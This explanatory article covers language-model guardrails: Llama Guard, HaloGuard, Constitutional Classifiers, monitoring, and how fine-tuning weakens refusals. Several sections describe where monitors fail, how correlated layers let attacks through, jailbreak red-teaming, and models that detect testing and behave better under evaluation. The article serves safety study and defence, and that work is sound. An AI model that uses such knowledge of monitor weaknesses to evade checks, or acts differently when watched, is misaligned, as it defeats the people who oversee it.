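# Guardrail models and post-deployment monitoring for language models, and the limits of one-off safety evaluations

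## How a deployed language model is made safe, and what a test of it measures

Guardrail models and post-deployment monitoring are safeguards that companies place around a large language model, the kind of AI program that powers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train the model to refuse harmful requests. They then add guardrail models, separate programs that label a prompt or response as allowed or not, and review conversations afterwards to find misuse that got through. Before release, the developer and sometimes an outside body test how well these measures work. Such a test measures one version of the product at one time, and the product usually keeps changing.

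### The model and the system around it

A language model, strictly speaking, is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how likely each next piece of text is, given the text so far. In today's commercial products, nothing a user types changes the weights. They change only when the developer releases a new version, and each fixed version is called a model snapshot. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) summarizes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. If a chatbot recalls a user's name from last week, software has stored the name and added it to the text the model works from, without changing the weights.

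People use a language model's weights as part of a larger system, which also includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation), tools such as web search, guardrail classifiers, rules about what each account may do, and monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model in September, describes one such system in enough detail to follow a single request through it.

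Suppose a user asks for help with a respiratory virus experiment that keeps failing. The question has legitimate and dangerous uses, and OpenAI restricts this kind of help for the general public. The response depends first on the user's account. A research organisation that OpenAI has vetted may get an answer that others don't, while the model refuses more strictly if an account looks high-risk. The model then processes the system prompt, the conversation so far and the question, and begins to generate a response. Trained-in safety takes effect at this point. It is the tendency to refuse or answer carefully that training has put into the model's weights.

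In higher-risk uses, other classifiers run while the model is still generating. These small classifiers, called probes, take the model's internal activations (its intermediate numbers) as input instead of its text. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system holds the text back from the user while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue. In every conversation, a fast classifier also sorts messages by topic. A message about virus work goes to a slower "safety reasoner", a specially trained model that classifies the response by threat type and blocks it if the risk is high. Engineers call this a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute checks everything and passes only suspicious items to one that needs more. Repeated attempts can lead to deeper automated review of the account, sometimes to human review, and in the worst cases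 to a ban.

Not every request goes through every safeguard. For example, OpenAI's monitor for signs that a model is acting outside its user's instructions does not run on one of the company's programming interfaces. A safeguard's coverage is the share of routes to a model on which it runs. Its accuracy makes no difference on routes where it does not run.

### Trained-in safety

A newly built language model has learned only to continue text, and it will continue a harmful request as readily as any other. Developers teach it to refuse through further training, called fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights but adds no explicit rules. They first train the model to imitate example conversations in which each request gets a good answer, which is sometimes a refusal. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns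 to predict which ones they prefer, and training makes highly scored answers more probable. Dung and Mai (2025) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that if the raters consistently reward harmless behaviour, probability shifts towards safer outputs. This depends on raters who can recognise a bad answer and a reward model that accurately represents their preferences. In one variant, another AI model does some of the rating, using a written set of principles. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, drops the reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

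These training methods give the model a tendency to refuse harmful requests. The model computes a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, and the software usually draws at random from those probabilities, so the model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, twenty times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (the setting that controls how much chance enters the draw). An AI judge labelled each answer as refusal, partial help or compliance, and between 18% and 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, got more than one label. The labels varied most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for prompts about self-harm. Some of the variation came from the judge, and the largest model had only 12 billion parameters, so the percentages may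 not carry over to the leading commercial models. Still, for one of the four models, a single try agreed with the verdict from repeated tries only 92.5% of the time, which is a problem for any test that asks each question once. Later training can also change the tendency. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which further fine-tuning substantially weakened a model's safeguards. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, describe the resulting guarantees as statistical rather than formal, because the training examples cover only a small fraction of what people might type.

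### What classifiers and monitoring add

A separate classifier that screens text, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is practical because the developer can change it without retraining the language model. If a new kind of misuse appears, engineers can add a category or lower a threshold and leave the model's weights alone. Ramnauth and colleagues point out that these classifiers are limited by their predefined categories and labelled training examples, so they can miss subtle harms and harms in other languages.

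A separate classifier can also fail in different cases from the model. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training alone doesn't establish how independent their failures are, so that has to be measured.

Monitoring means reviewing conversations or accounts after the model has responded, to find misuse or failures and act on them. Blocking stops a request or response while the user waits. Monitoring is too late to do that, but the reviewer has more time and can look across many conversations. OpenAI lists among its threats a user who combines individually permissible steps, spread over several sessions or accounts, into something harmful. A classifier that examines one exchange at a time would miss this. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one remedy, in which software summarises each interaction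 and then analyses the summaries together. This can reveal activity that looks like a violation only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Developers judge a detector by its recall, the share of harmful items it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Most detectors give each item a score and flag it if the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also causes more false alarms, so a recall figure means little without the matching false-positive rate. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for a probe that looks for help with cyberattacks. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation records, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test, and a language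 model monitoring the text caught 72.7%. Those harmless records were deliberately difficult, so the probe should disturb fewer than 5% of ordinary users, though we can't tell from this figure how many fewer.

The person who has to act on a flag needs a third quantity, precision, which is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Precision depends on how common harm is. If 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful, a detector with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate catches 95 of them and also flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 95 divided by 10,095, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

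In general, if π is the share of conversations that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, precision is rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)). When harm is rare the second term in the denominator swamps the first. The same detector, on the same 10 million conversations, does very differently as π changes:

| Share harmful | Harmful conversations | Caught | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
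| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,900 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,990 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 950 | about 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |

Overlooking this effect is known as the base-rate fallacy. The effect makes it hard to apply precision figures published for one setting to another. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict misconduct before it happens, uses 8% as its realistic rate of bad cases, which is eight thousand times the rate in the worked example.

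Real detectors do worse than the imaginary one. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors meant to flag when an attacker has taken over an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). One detector scored 0.879 on AUROC, a common summary measure, which means that given one attacked and one harmless case at random, it ranks the attacked case as more suspicious about 88% of the time. With the threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases. When attacks made up 0.1% of cases, only 0.4% of its alerts were real attacks.

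The harm from low precision depends on what happens after a flag. If the flag blocks a response, the detector in the worked example interrupts one harmless conversation in a thousand. Most of those users can rephrase or move on, and a company may well accept these interruptions in order to stop 95 dangerous exchanges out of 100. Poor precision can therefore be acceptable in a blocking system as long as the false-positive rate is low. If the 5% limit that Alfano and colleagues used were applied to ordinary traffic, the same service would interrupt half a million harmless conversations.

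If people review the flagged conversations, they have to read about 106 to find one that matters. At five minutes each, the 10,095 flagged conversations would take about 840 hours. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of detectors for hidden manipulation by language models, warns that false alerts can overwhelm auditors when prevalence is low. For half the flags to be correct without losing recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly one in 100,000.

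The usual way to reduce false alarms is a cascade, in which a second detector examines only the conversations the first one flagged. Suppose the second detector examines the 10,095 flagged conversations, again catches 95% of the harmful ones, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Human reviewers then receive about 90 harmful and 100 harmless conversations, which is a manageable number. The 1% is optimistic, though, because the second detector sees only harmless conversations that looked harmful to the first. The hijacked-agent detector described above flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases but 38.7% of harmless cases that were hard to tell from attacks.

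If a company automatically banned users after a single flag from such a detector, about 99 in 100 bans would hit the wrong person. Companies look at wider patterns before they ban, but they still make mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the appeals. That percentage isn't the error rate for all bans, because most banned users never appealed and the company was reviewing its own decisions.

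### When layers fail together

Developers often justify stacking safeguards by comparing them to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but something gets through only where the holes line up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence" on this basis, and the argument depends largely on the layers being independent.

If two safety layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, the first lets through 10 of every 100. If the layers' errors are independent, the second misses one of those 10. But if requests that get past the first layer also tend to get past the second, the second might miss five of them. Both layers can still score 90% when tested separately, because the second layer's other five misses are among requests the first has already stopped. Only a test of the two together shows the difference. Dung and Mai give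 an extreme example with ten layers that each fail one time in ten. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, and once in ten if their failures coincided perfectly.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured a case very close to the two-layer example. The layers were gates that approve or stop an action an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database, and the test included 560 actions that the gates should have stopped. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of these. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% on its own, but only 1.3% when paired with a judge, almost exactly the rate expected if their misses were independent. Yang also found that improving one layer may not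 help the stack. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's own misses by a fifth but stopped nothing that any combination of three judges had let through.

The judges may fail together because similar training gave them the same blind spots, or because some cases are hard for all of them, and Yang's data could not separate the two explanations. Human programmers show the same pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson asked people to write programs independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. The encouraging result for rules and judges has a more serious limit, because nobody in Yang's test was trying to get past them. An attacker who knows both layers can look for cases that both miss.

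### What a test covers

A point-in-time evaluation tests one version of a model or system, in one configuration, during one period. Nearly all the safety results that developers publish at release come from such evaluations. Even on the day of the test, the results depend on the configuration. OpenAI ran its main tests of Astra's refusals on the model without the surrounding safeguards, and notes that its tests with adversarial prompts measure only "one layer of robustness in our safety stack". Testing the model alone is a sensible way to find out whether training worked, but it doesn't give the rate at which harmful answers reach users, which could be much lower with the classifiers running.

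Test conditions differ from ordinary use in other ways. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, observe that most pre-release tests take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real interactions. They add that some models have detected that they were being tested. Because of this evaluation awareness, a model may behave better in the test than afterwards. When OpenAI used Astra to rerun coding tasks from its own staff's work, the model's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 8.83% of cases, against 0.75% in the original traffic. Several different models had produced the original traffic, so the gap may partly reflect differences between models.

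After the test, several things can change:

- The weights change with each new version. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company explained that it could now improve models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run, and so needed tests that could keep up.
- An operator can rewrite the system prompt without any training at all, and the new instructions apply to every conversation that follows.
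- New features, such as memory, web access or connections to other software, give the model material to work from and actions to take that the test did not include. Less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model.
- Developers adjust the safeguards, move thresholds and extend or narrow coverage. A change of weights can force a change here too, because activation patterns differ between models and OpenAI has to train and tune its activation classifiers separately for each one.
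- Users and uses change even when the developer touches nothing. New groups arrive, people find new purposes for the product, and the share of harmful requests rises or falls, which alters the precision of every detector.

An evaluation of a deployed system can become outdated before the model is next updated, because the other items on the list can change while the weights stay the same. The Oxford essay treats an evaluation as valid until the next update, which holds only for the weights. Yang's rule layer illustrates how much a change of use can matter. It missed 6.1% of dangerous actions in a collection its developers had already used to patch gaps in the rules, but 52.9% in an outside collection drawn from areas the rules did not target, such as cloud accounts and databases.

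## Llama Guard and its successors: separate models that screen text

Many companies that run a chatbot did not build its language model. Some pay for access to a commercial model, and others download an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published. Either way, they often fine-tune the model on examples from their own business, such as past customer questions with good answers. The developer ran its safety tests on the original model, not on the fine-tuned version that the company's customers use.

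### How harmless training weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning a model on harmless material can weaken its refusals. They fine-tuned both OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and on Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

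After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for the Llama model. Training on Dolly raised the shares somewhat less, to 23.9% and 12.1%. Adding examples of refusals to the training data only partly helped. GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave answers with the worst grade 19.7% of the time with 500 refusals mixed into Alpaca, and 22.1% of the time with 1,000.

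Newer models have the same weakness, and very little data is enough to expose it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100 Alpaca examples. The share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen. The training was fairly rough, with five passes over the same examples, and Llama's score on a general knowledge test also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, which an operator would probably notice. But Qwen lost less than five points on the same test, so its operator could easily have missed the change.

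Fine-tuning a model on harmless material such as recipes and trivia can weaken its refusals to help with crime. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the content of the training data matters or only the act of training. After they fine-tuned two small models on Alpaca and Dolly, both models fulfilled more harmful requests, whichever dataset was used. They then replaced the human-written answers with ones that one of the models had produced itself. When they trained that model on its own answers, its refusals weakened far less, so the damage seems to come mostly from content that is new to the model.

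Guo and colleagues found that the model still registers a harmful request internally after fine-tuning. Its middle layers still produce a signal that favours refusal, but a competing signal that favours answering has grown stronger. When they copied the final layer's activations from a safety-trained model into its fine-tuned copy, at the point where the answer begins, they restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This also explains why ten training examples of refusals were enough to bring unsafe answers back to zero.

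An easy repair helps only operators who know their model needs it. Fraser and colleagues suspect that most well-intentioned developers don't know, and their own measurements show how hard it is to find out. After the same training on the same data, one of their models fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the harmful requests, depending only on the random seed. An operator may also be using a model that someone else fine-tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) notes that public hubs offer such models, and that an organisation can use one without repeating the original safety training.

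LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and trains a small set of extra ones, reduces the risk. After LoRA training on 100 examples, Guo and colleagues measured unsafe answers at only 2.4% for the Llama model and 4.5% for the Qwen model. With 5,000 examples, the figures were 44.8% and 9.1%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school mathematics problems also weakened safety substantially in two models. LoRA is a sensible default, but an operator who uses it still has to test the resulting model.

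When customers fine-tune a model through a paid service, its developer can add safety examples to the training, test the new model and decline to serve it. The developer can do none of this once the weights are on someone else's computer. Qi and colleagues suggest that licences for open-weight models could require safety checks before anyone releases a fine-tuned version, but they concede that such terms are difficult to enforce. Similarly, a developer can publish a guard model alongside its language model and recommend it, but can't make anyone run it.

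An operator who does run one gets a second set of weights that fine-tuning of the main model does not touch.

### How Llama Guard classifies a conversation

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) explain in *Llama Guard* that existing moderation tools had fixed policies and did not distinguish between what a user asks and what an AI answers. They instead took an ordinary language model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and fine-tuned it for classification.

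Each time the guard runs, software fills in a template and gives the model the resulting text. The template has four parts:

- an instruction that tells the model whether to judge the user's messages or the AI's
- a numbered list of harm categories, with a description of what each one allows and forbids
- the conversation
- the format of the answer, which must begin with "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, give the numbers of the violated categories on a second line

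The 2023 list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The category descriptions matter as much as the names. Under suicide and self-harm, for example, even an entirely supportive response to someone who expresses an intent to harm themselves is a violation if it doesn't link to health resources.

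Llama Guard's answer also yields a numerical score. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token (a word or part of a word), so the software can compare the probability that the first token is "unsafe" with the operator's threshold.

Inan and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America. The guard first checks the prompt. The question violates none of the categories, so the guard outputs "safe" and the question goes to the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot tells the user to steal one from the zoo. The software fills in the template again, this time with an instruction to judge the AI's message, and the guard outputs "unsafe" with the number for criminal planning. If the probability of "unsafe" were 0.83, a threshold of 0.5 would block the reply and a threshold of 0.9 would let it through.

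The two checks use the same weights and differ only in the wording of the instruction. An operator who checked only prompts to save computing time would have missed the advice to steal a tiger.

Because the categories are part of the input, an operator can also shorten the list. If only one category remains, the score measures only that kind of harm. In some training examples, Inan and colleagues deleted the category that the text violated and changed the correct answer to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply the list it was given rather than a fixed idea of harm.

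### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar data

The training data was small by the standards of language models. Inan and colleagues took opening prompts from a public Anthropic dataset on harmlessness, had one of Meta's models write a mixture of cooperative and refusing responses, and asked Meta's in-house red team to label both the prompts and the responses. They used a random three quarters of the resulting 13,997 prompt-response pairs for training and kept the rest for testing.

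Their measure of success was the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. To compute it, one moves the threshold from high to low, plots precision against recall at every step and takes the area beneath the curve. A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector that scores items at random gets roughly the share of harmful items in the test. They compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation service and with Perspective, a Google tool that rates online comments for toxicity:

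| Detector | Llama Guard test, prompts | Llama Guard test, responses | OpenAI moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard did much better on its own test than on others. The test items came from the same source as its training data, and the same team had labelled them by the same rules. OpenAI's service had a similar advantage on OpenAI's dataset, where it narrowly beat Llama Guard. Neither system had that advantage on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, and all three systems tested scored lower on it.

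Part of the drop may come from the measure, AUPRC. About 48% of the prompts in Llama Guard's dataset were harmful, so random scoring would get about 0.48. The same detector gets a lower AUPRC on a dataset with a smaller share of harmful items, because precision falls when harmful items are rarer. Scores are therefore strictly comparable only within a column, not across a row.

Some categories also had little data, which the overall figures don't show. Only 89 of the 13,997 prompts concerned suicide and self-harm, which leaves about 22 for the test. Llama Guard scored 0.842 on these, but changing two or three labels could have moved the score noticeably.

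### Guards that take a written policy as input

A company's rules rarely match Meta's six categories. A bank may want to forbid investment advice, and a harm-reduction charity may need to discuss drugs. Inan and colleagues found that Llama Guard could adapt to new rules without retraining. On OpenAI's dataset, the model scored 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 when they put OpenAI's categories in the template, and 0.872 when they also included two to four examples for each category.

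OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model released in October 2025, checks text against a policy that the operator writes and sends with each request. The operator can change the rules by editing the policy. The model reasons through the policy in writing before giving a verdict, but this takes more time and computing power than producing a single word, which matters if a user is waiting.

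*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute in India, describes the opposite approach, in which the developers first wrote a very detailed policy and then trained small models to apply it. The method follows Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which also learn from examples that a language model generates from written rules. HaloGuard's rules cover 29 harmful subjects and 17 harmless ones, divided into 2,940 subcategories. The developers used these to generate about 1.26 million training prompts in 46 languages. The two resulting models, released in July 2026, have 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, so both are smaller than the original Llama Guard.

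Only 35% of those prompts are harmful. Another 48% are "harmless-boundary" prompts, which resemble harmful ones in topic and vocabulary but have a legitimate purpose. For example, a fire investigator might ask about accelerants and burn patterns in the same words as someone seeking help with arson. These prompts are meant to stop the model from treating alarming words as proof of bad intent. The remaining 17% are ordinary requests.

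HaloGuard's makers tested it on the prompts from seven public benchmarks and reported F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold, which is low if either is low. The 0.8-billion-parameter model averaged 90.9 out of 100 and the 4-billion-parameter model 92.1. The best of the other open guards they tested, PolyGuard-Qwen, averaged 87.0. Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter descendant of the original 2023 Llama Guard, averaged 75.9.

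On two of the seven benchmarks, several guards score 97 or higher, so those tests hardly separate them. The differences are larger on ToxicChat, where Llama Guard 4 scored 51.3 and the smaller HaloGuard scored 83.5. On the Aegis benchmark, however, several Qwen3Guard models beat HaloGuard by about four points.

The smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. (The report gives two different pairs of error rates for the larger model, so the smaller model's figures are safer to rely on.) HaloGuard's developers then reviewed 1,420 failures, by hand or by machine, against their own rules. They decided that the benchmark's label was wrong in about half of these cases, and in 77% of the harmful prompts that HaloGuard had supposedly missed. One benchmark had labelled "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. After these corrections, the miss rate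 fell to 3.1%.

Some of those labels do look silly, but the makers were judging their own model by their own rules, and a company with stricter rules on jokes about men and women might agree with the benchmark's labels. A guard's error rate always depends on someone's definition of harm, so the most useful test for an operator uses a sample of its own traffic, labelled according to its own policy.

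### Unfamiliar prompts and other languages

The style of HaloGuard's training prompts is based partly on the published training portions of benchmark datasets. The test portions were kept out, so the test prompts were new to the model, but their style may not have been, and a business's customers may write quite differently.

A second set of results in the same report gives some idea of how much the error rates can move. It breaks down the performance of the 0.8-billion model by language:

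| Languages | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |

Even in English, the model wrongly flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts here, compared with 4.3% on the seven benchmarks. It also missed fewer harmful prompts, 0.3% rather than 9.5%, so a lower threshold could explain the difference, but so could different prompts. Either way, an operator who relied on the 4.3% figure could get five times as many false alarms as expected.

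In the Indic and Southeast Asian groups, the guard flagged about two thirds of harmless prompts, which would make a chatbot nearly useless. The 4-billion model did only slightly better, at 60.7% and 52.6%. These figures may cover only Hindi and Thai, because the report's overall average, 23.9%, is what the language mix of PolyGuardPrompts would produce, and that public benchmark includes no other Indic or Southeast Asian languages. If so, the figures may not hold for Tamil or Vietnamese.

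The developers attribute the guard's weaker results in Indic and Southeast Asian languages to limited training data, and say that these two groups had the smallest shares of harmful examples. But by their own figures, harmful prompts made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with only 25.4% of the data for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The guard did far better in those three languages, so the cause remains unclear.

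An earlier version of HaloGuard shows one cause of such errors. Its developers had translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, so the model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Translating harmless prompts as well reduced the problem but did not remove it.

The translations were difficult to produce. Some of the language models used as translators refused to translate harmful prompts, and one refusal in Swahili got into the data because the filter looked for English phrases. A checking model rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that a manual review found accurate. The training data includes seven African languages, but the breakdown by language has no row for them.

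All of Llama Guard's fine-tuning data was in English, and Inan and colleagues gave no assurance that it would work in other languages. Translation may not fully fix this limitation, because a translated prompt still reflects what the English writers considered harmful. A local slur, or a form of fraud that depends on one country's benefits system, appears in the training data only if someone included it in the English rules.

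### Harmless requests that a guard blocks

Checking only the prompt, as HaloGuard 1.0 does, is another source of false alarms because the guard must decide without seeing the main model's answer. Li and Zhan (2026) studied this problem in *Safe Responses Matter*, using models that accept images as well as text. They observe that a safety-trained model often handles a risky request well on its own. It may refuse, or explain why the plan is illegal and suggest an alternative. If the guard blocks the prompt, the user gets a standard refusal instead.

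Li and Zhan took questions from the XSTest test that sound dangerous but are harmless, and added matching pictures. They gave these to the model LLaVA 1.6 with and without several recent guards, and the guards made it refuse substantially more often. As a remedy, Li and Zhan propose a set of probes trained to predict whether the model's next answer will be harmful. If the model is about to properly refuse a request, the request counts as safe.

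A guard that relies on the main model's own refusals works only as well as those refusals. It also gives up some of the independence that justified a second layer, and the operators who most need a guard are those whose fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals. Llama Guard's check on responses instead judges the text the model has produced, but the user must either wait for the check or risk seeing part of an answer before the system withdraws it.

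Long texts are more likely to cause false alarms. HaloGuard's training prompts had at most 1,200 tokens, perhaps two pages of English. For much longer texts, its developers propose cutting the text into overlapping windows and flagging the whole text if any window looks unsafe. If each window had a 4.3% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, a harmless document of four windows would be flagged about 16% of the time. Neighbouring windows share text, so the true figure is probably lower, but it still rises with length.

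### An attempt at proof

Benchmarks reveal a classifier's misses only on prompts that somebody has tried. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues looked for a mathematical guarantee that would cover a whole region of harmful prompts. In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (May 2026), they reported that no such guarantee held for any of the three classifiers they examined.

They trained the classifiers themselves on a public safety dataset, starting from two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, and from Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier turns a prompt into a long list of numbers x, the activations of its last layer, and computes a score from them:

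f(x) = σ(w·x + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The function σ converts any number into a score between 0 and 1, and a larger input always gives a larger score.

Kezins and colleagues then ran 10,000 toxic statements through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting points. In each dimension i, the box extends from the lowest observed value lᵢ to the highest, uᵢ. Because σ only ever rises, the lowest score in the box has to be at the corner where every term of the sum is as small as possible:

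z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If σ(z_min) is above the threshold, this proves that the classifier flags every point in the box. Otherwise, the box contains at least one point that the classifier does not flag.

Suppose there are two dimensions, w is (2, −1), b is 0, and the box runs from 1 to 3 in the first dimension and from 0 to 4 in the second. A point in the middle of the harmful statements, say (2, 1), has the sum 3 and a score of 0.95. The box still fails at a threshold of 0.5, because its lowest-scoring corner, (1, 4), has the sum −2 and a score of 0.12.

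Every box failed for all three classifiers at both thresholds that Kezins and colleagues tried. Smaller boxes around clusters of similar statements also failed.

This evidence is limited. The worst corner is a combination of numbers that perhaps no real sentence would produce, and the method can't convert it back into text. More importantly, some of the 10,000 toxic statements already scored far below the threshold, as low as 0.002. A box drawn around all the statements must fail if the classifier misses even one of them, so for the single large box, the proof adds little to what running the statements through the classifier had already shown.

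The result also does not apply directly to Llama Guard, HaloGuard or any commercial system. Kezins and colleagues tested only their own classifiers, on toxic language only, and analysed only the last step of the calculation. They acknowledge that their analysis reaches no conclusion about harms missing from their 10,000 statements, such as help with weapons or self-harm.

The Llama-based classifier caught all 100 harmful items in a small test but missed some toxic statements in the larger collection. These results are consistent, since a detector that misses 3% of harmful items still has about a one in twenty chance of catching 100 out of 100. At its best-balanced threshold, 0.48, the BERT classifier caught 86 of the 100 harmful items and wrongly flagged 6 of 100 harmless ones. At a threshold of 0.13, it caught all 100 harmful items but wrongly flagged 59 of the harmless ones.

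### Guard models age

A guard model's knowledge is fixed when its training ends, but users keep finding new subjects and new words for old ones. Inan and colleagues warned that Llama Guard might judge wrongly when a case requires knowledge beyond its training data. A policy supplied at run time helps with new rules, because an operator can add a paragraph about a newly banned drug the same day. It helps less with new facts, and the guard may not recognise a new street name for the drug if neither the policy nor the training data contains it.

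HaloGuard's makers plan to keep adding new red-teaming examples and retraining. Each retrained version is a different model, so its error rates have to be measured again. Operators who don't update keep the old weights and categories. A company that installed Llama Guard in 2023 and kept the default list would still be screening for six kinds of harm, with no category for privacy violations or disinformation, which HaloGuard's rules cover.

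## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: blocking in real time

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers run while the user waits and can stop a response partway through. They cover far fewer subjects than Llama Guard and HaloGuard, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Llama Guard and HaloGuard were tested on fixed sets of prompts, which don't change when a guard blocks them, whereas Anthropic paid people to try to defeat its classifiers.

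Constitutional classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focused on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on nearly every question in a subject. They reason that an untrained person who wants to make a weapon needs detailed answers to many questions in a row and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A strategy with a 60% chance of getting a full answer at each step would get ten full answers in a row only 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues used a similar calculation but warn that it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. An attacker who can retry, or fill the gaps from a textbook, would do better.

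### The 2025 system

The developers begin with a constitution, a written list of the kinds of content they permit and forbid. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of school chemistry and household chemicals, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example that a user may have a recipe for mustard but not for mustard gas. The permitted categories limit how many harmless chemistry questions the classifiers block.

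A language model without safety training then generates prompts in every category, with harmful and harmless responses. Software translates and paraphrases these and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. Contractors supply ordinary harmless prompts. If a new threat appears, the developers can edit the rules, generate more data and retrain.

Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier labels the prompt. The output classifier estimates, after each token the model generates, the probability that the complete response will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the response. Users can therefore read the text as it appears, without waiting for a check of the whole answer.

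In a test of an early prototype, 183 active red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for a commercial product.

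The improved version had a longer list of permitted content and ran on a smaller model. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers running. The classifiers needed 23.7% more computing power and raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant.

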